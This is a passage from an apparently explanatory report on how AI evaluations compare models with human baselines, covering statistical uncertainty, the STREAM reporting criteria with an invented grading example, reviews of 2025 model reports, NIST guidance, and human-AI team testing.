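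Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure judgment about experiments, so they let the experts use AI for programming but not for designing experiments or interpreting results. Both experts and models described their experiments in words to the same AI coder, which ran them without being told whether a person or a model had written the description. Both groups had the same limits of 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall. The researchers also paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. This setup isolates the skill under study and gives people a good chance to show it.

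Srivastava and colleagues let their participants use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Opus 4.8. The AI agent in their comparison ran on the same model, so the results show roughly what a person adds to it. On compliance review, for instance, both people scored well above the AI working alone. The results can't show whether the AI beats an unaided person, and it might do better against people who had to write every line themselves. Kulveit and colleagues want the field to ask about people and AI working together, and this design fits that question if researchers also test the people without AI.

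A ban on AI tools is also hard to enforce outside a supervised room. The *AwarenessBench* instructions forbid AI tools and search engines, but participants fill in the questionnaire whenever it suits them. If some of them consult a chatbot anyway, the human score will partly reflect the chatbot's answers.

### Putting uncertainty on both sides

Researchers often report a model's score with an interval and treat the human score as exact. The better approach is to report the difference between the two with an interval of its own. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures its typical random error, is

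$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{model}}^2 + SE_{\text{human}}^2}.$$

On SimpleBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 percent and nine people averaged 83.7. With the spread of 10 points assumed earlier, the human average has a standard error of 3.3 points. The model's standard error is about 2.3 points if the 213 questions are treated as a sample of all those the test could have included. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of 4.1 points. The model is ahead by 2.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 points behind to 11 points ahead.

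When people and models answer the same questions, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, so the errors in those scores are not fully independent. Researchers can then use a bootstrap, in which they draw questions and people at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference between the scores. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results forms the confidence interval.

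This procedure can easily leave out the people. Holmes and Schmitt, for example, redraw only the problems and warn that their intervals do not cover noise in the human times. No method helps much when there are very few people. For the two compliance reviewers in AppSci-Bench, who scored 0.43 and 0.66, the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval that extends past both ends of the scale, so reporting the two scores is more informative.

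Jaffe and Sherburn resample the tasks and the models' runs but keep the human results fixed. They find that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 uses computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If a different group of experts had needed 13 percent less computing time, the lower end would have fallen to 1, which is a tie. The evidence that Opus 5.5 beat these 24 people's best attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would beat another group recruited the same way.

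## Reporting a baseline and judging one

Most readers see only the published account of a baseline, so they can judge only the choices it describes. A reporting checklist sets out what the account should contain, which makes omissions easy to spot, but it is much less useful for judging the quality of the study. For example, a developer might openly report that it underpaid its baseliners, but its human score would probably still be too low.

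McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a model report can meet their STREAM standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as outside reviewers get enough information to discover the flaws. They therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

They did try to make it hard for developers to comply without disclosing anything useful. A developer could give one vague sentence in answer to a general question about how it built a test, so they ask for specifics, such as whether anyone reviewed the answer key independently. They also count only what appears in the model report itself, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. A developer gets no credit for a human score that the benchmark's creators published elsewhere.

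### What STREAM requires

Five of STREAM's 28 criteria concern baselines. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point if it also gives the details required for full credit. The first three rows of the table apply when the developer has a human baseline, and the last two when it does not.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number and qualifications; for experts, their specific fields and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything about recruitment likely to bias the sample |
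| Scores | A suitable summary of their performance, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
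| Substitute comparison | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the comparison is valid and useful, and its main uncertainties |

For guidance on carrying out a baseline study, McCaslin and colleagues refer developers to Wei and colleagues.

A baseline needs only a mean to earn half credit for scores, even if it reports no measure of uncertainty or the people answered different questions from the model. Both faults occurred among the 115 baselines reviewed.

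### Grading an invented report

The following passage is invented, and so is the study it describes.

> Our model answered 68 percent of 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. Twelve experts with doctorates in microbiology or virology averaged 61 percent. They had up to six hours and could use the internet but not AI tools. The model therefore exceeds expert performance.

This passage meets the minimum on all three human-baseline criteria, so it earns 1.5 points out of 3. A reader learns that the baseliners had relevant training, that they could look things up, and that the model scored above their average. The final sentence makes a broader claim about experts in general. The passage doesn't explain how the twelve baseliners were recruited, how much their scores varied or whether they had any incentive to try. It's also unclear whether they answered all 100 questions. If they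 did, they had at most 3.6 minutes for each, which may be too little for a troubleshooting problem.

Now suppose the developer adds a second invented passage.

> All twelve experts work in one university department that collaborates with us. They answered 40 questions that we selected, while the model answered all 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for their mean score is 52 to 70 percent. We report the mean because we are interested in typical experts. We paid each expert a flat $100, and the typical expert spent two minutes per question.

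The report now deserves all 3 points, although the study is the same and looks worse. The confidence interval includes the model's 68 percent, so the 7-point lead could be due to chance in who took part. The typical expert used about 80 minutes of the six hours and was paid the same fee whatever the result, so the human score probably understates what these people can do. Colleagues from one department may also share knowledge gaps, which the confidence interval does not account for.

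A reader can use the additions to decide what to request next. The developer already has the model's answers to the 40 selected questions and could publish its score on them with very little extra work. If the model got only 55 percent of those right, it would trail the experts instead of leading them. Fixing the other problems requires a new study with better recruitment and pay. Until then, a safety team could reasonably treat the model as possibly at expert level and test it further, but the developer could not claim that it had surpassed experts.

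A checklist also depends on developers' honesty. They have to disclose differences between the human and model tests only if there are any, so a grader may take silence to mean that people and the model answered the same questions.

### Three model reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the chemical and biological benchmarks in the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to fit the standard. The three reports were among the most detailed available at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or had published too little to grade.

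Two analysts independently graded most of the evaluations, but only one made the initial assessment of Gemini's. All three authors then discussed every judgment and settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the grades. All three had also helped write STREAM, so their study can show how well reports meet the standard but not whether it contains the right criteria.

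Of the 23 criteria counted, the three reports together met 16 at least partly, including eight fully, and did not meet the other seven. These totals use the best example of each practice from any developer, and individual evaluations did much worse. In the o3 report, a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. The best evaluation in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the developers included an example question, gave full details of how they had elicited the model's performance, or said what concrete results would have changed their conclusions.

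All three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and all three could easily have improved their reporting of it. A reader needs both human scores and labelled confidence intervals for the models, but OpenAI and Anthropic left out the intervals, and Google DeepMind left out the human scores.

Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed a somewhat better score on each of six tests. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original chart had suggested a routine upgrade, but with the expert scores added, the model appeared to be at or near expert level on all six tests, which matters far more for a decision about risk. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts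 took a harder version of the test, and the other five comparisons depend on the quality of the published baselines.

### Newer evidence and official guidance

A much larger survey suggests that reporting was still incomplete in 2026. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, mostly automatically. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in, equivalent to three of 28.

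Researchers probably document more than the second figure suggests. The documentation came from automatically generated records, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark therefore scored low because it had no record, regardless of what its creators had published. The survey also doesn't count human baselines separately, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that completeness does not measure rigor.

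They collect information automatically partly because they think checklists burden evaluators and duplicate work. They also note that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reports, recommends measuring the effort of reporting alongside how well readers understand the result. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the effort with a three-page template, and found when writing their own examples that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. For human baselines, somebody still has to write those sentences, since software cannot collect details of the baseliners' pay or recruitment that nobody has recorded.

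In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It does not mention human baselines, though the draft itself may. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers statistical uncertainty and how to qualify claims, and both would apply to a claim that a model outperforms people.

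*Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft, is more explicit. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to consider human or AI baselines, which "should themselves be statistically robust", but does not explain how to recruit, pay or test the people for a human baseline.

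### When a developer does not test people

Developers can have valid reasons to omit a human baseline, and McCaslin and colleagues expect most of these to be of two kinds. Testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or danger, for instance if the task involves making a prohibited substance. Or it may be uninformative, because the task is trivial for people or weaker models already score far above experts.

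Cost is often a weaker reason to forgo a human baseline than it seems. In one sample passage, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which costs up to $24,000 before bonuses. A company that trains frontier models can afford that, but a university group may not be able to. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 110 experts and raise the cost to about $176,000. A developer may also find a usable human score in the literature, as Reed and colleagues did for Gemini.

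Legal obstacles can be more serious. Another sample passage is about a test of knowledge that falls under US export controls. Every participant would have to qualify as a "US person", and official approval for each technical area would take 6 to 12 months. The hypothetical developer instead asks eight biosecurity experts which scores would be worrying. Over three rounds of discussion, they agree that 45 to 65 percent would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning.

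Such a panel gives a developer a threshold, but its members estimate what a score would mean without anyone having taken the test. If the questions are easier than they think, ordinary graduate students might score 70 percent, and a model that reached the threshold would cause a false alarm. If the questions are harder, experts might average 40 percent, and a model that scored 44 percent would cause no concern even though it outperformed them. Comparing the model with other models avoids this guesswork but brings back the ratcheting problem.

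The claim that people are no longer an informative comparison depends on an earlier human baseline. If poorly motivated experts set that baseline too low, every later report that cites it as a reason not to test people repeats the error. This matters much more when models lead by five points than when they lead by 40.

A developer that omits a human baseline can earn full marks on the STREAM criteria that apply to it if it justifies the omission and its substitute well. A developer with an excellent human baseline can also earn full marks but has much better evidence, so STREAM scores need careful reading.

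### Testing people together with AI

Some researchers think the field compares the wrong things, and even a perfectly run baseline would not answer their objection. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. For example, many people might do the same writing or coding task with different models, and researchers would compare the outcomes. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that this would steer developers towards helping people instead of replacing them. Such evaluations would also measure qualities such as helpfulness directly, and could be harder and more realistic.

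Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar objection, partly because technologies that complement workers tend to raise productivity and can raise wages, while those that replace workers can push wages down. They also argue that testing an AI alone neglects skills a good colleague needs, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team do worse, because people struggle to predict how a complex model will behave.

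The argument also applies to safety tests. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is in effect a test of a person with an AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text partly supports this view, because its imaginary developer relies mainly on a study of novices working with the model and treats a multiple-choice benchmark as supporting evidence.

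Critics can reply that team tests are slow and expensive, since researchers need ethics approval and must recruit and coordinate participants. People also differ in ability, motivation and skill with AI, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce, and good collaboration is hard to define. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can share testing platforms, use adequate samples and validated questionnaires, and test early designs on AI models that simulate human partners. They concede that these models probably underrepresent fatigue, cognitive biases and the variety of real users, so they would use the simulations mainly for quick screening.

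Kulveit and colleagues' reply on cost is their least convincing. Researchers can compare one good baseline of unaided people with many successive models, as long as the test stays the same. A test of human-AI teams needs new sessions with people for every model, and developers release models every few months. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore reserve tests with real participants mostly for systems close to deployment, and use simulated partners before that.

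They also concede that solo tests serve a different purpose from team tests. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe on its own. They complain that researchers often treat solo performance as the only thing worth testing, which is a much milder objection to human baselines than their term "Replacement Paradigm" suggests.

In a proposed first study, participants would fix real problems in open-source software. Some would work without AI, some would work with it in real time, and some would hand work back and forth with it. The AI would also work alone. If the unaided participants were less skilled or less motivated than the others, the study would exaggerate how much the AI helps.

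The intended use determines which comparison matters. Princeton University's comment gives the example of an AI agent that is right 90 percent of the time, which may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. A company that wants an AI to approve refunds unsupervised needs to know how the AI performs by itself. If the company wants its refund staff to use the AI instead, it needs to know how much better they do with the AI than without it.
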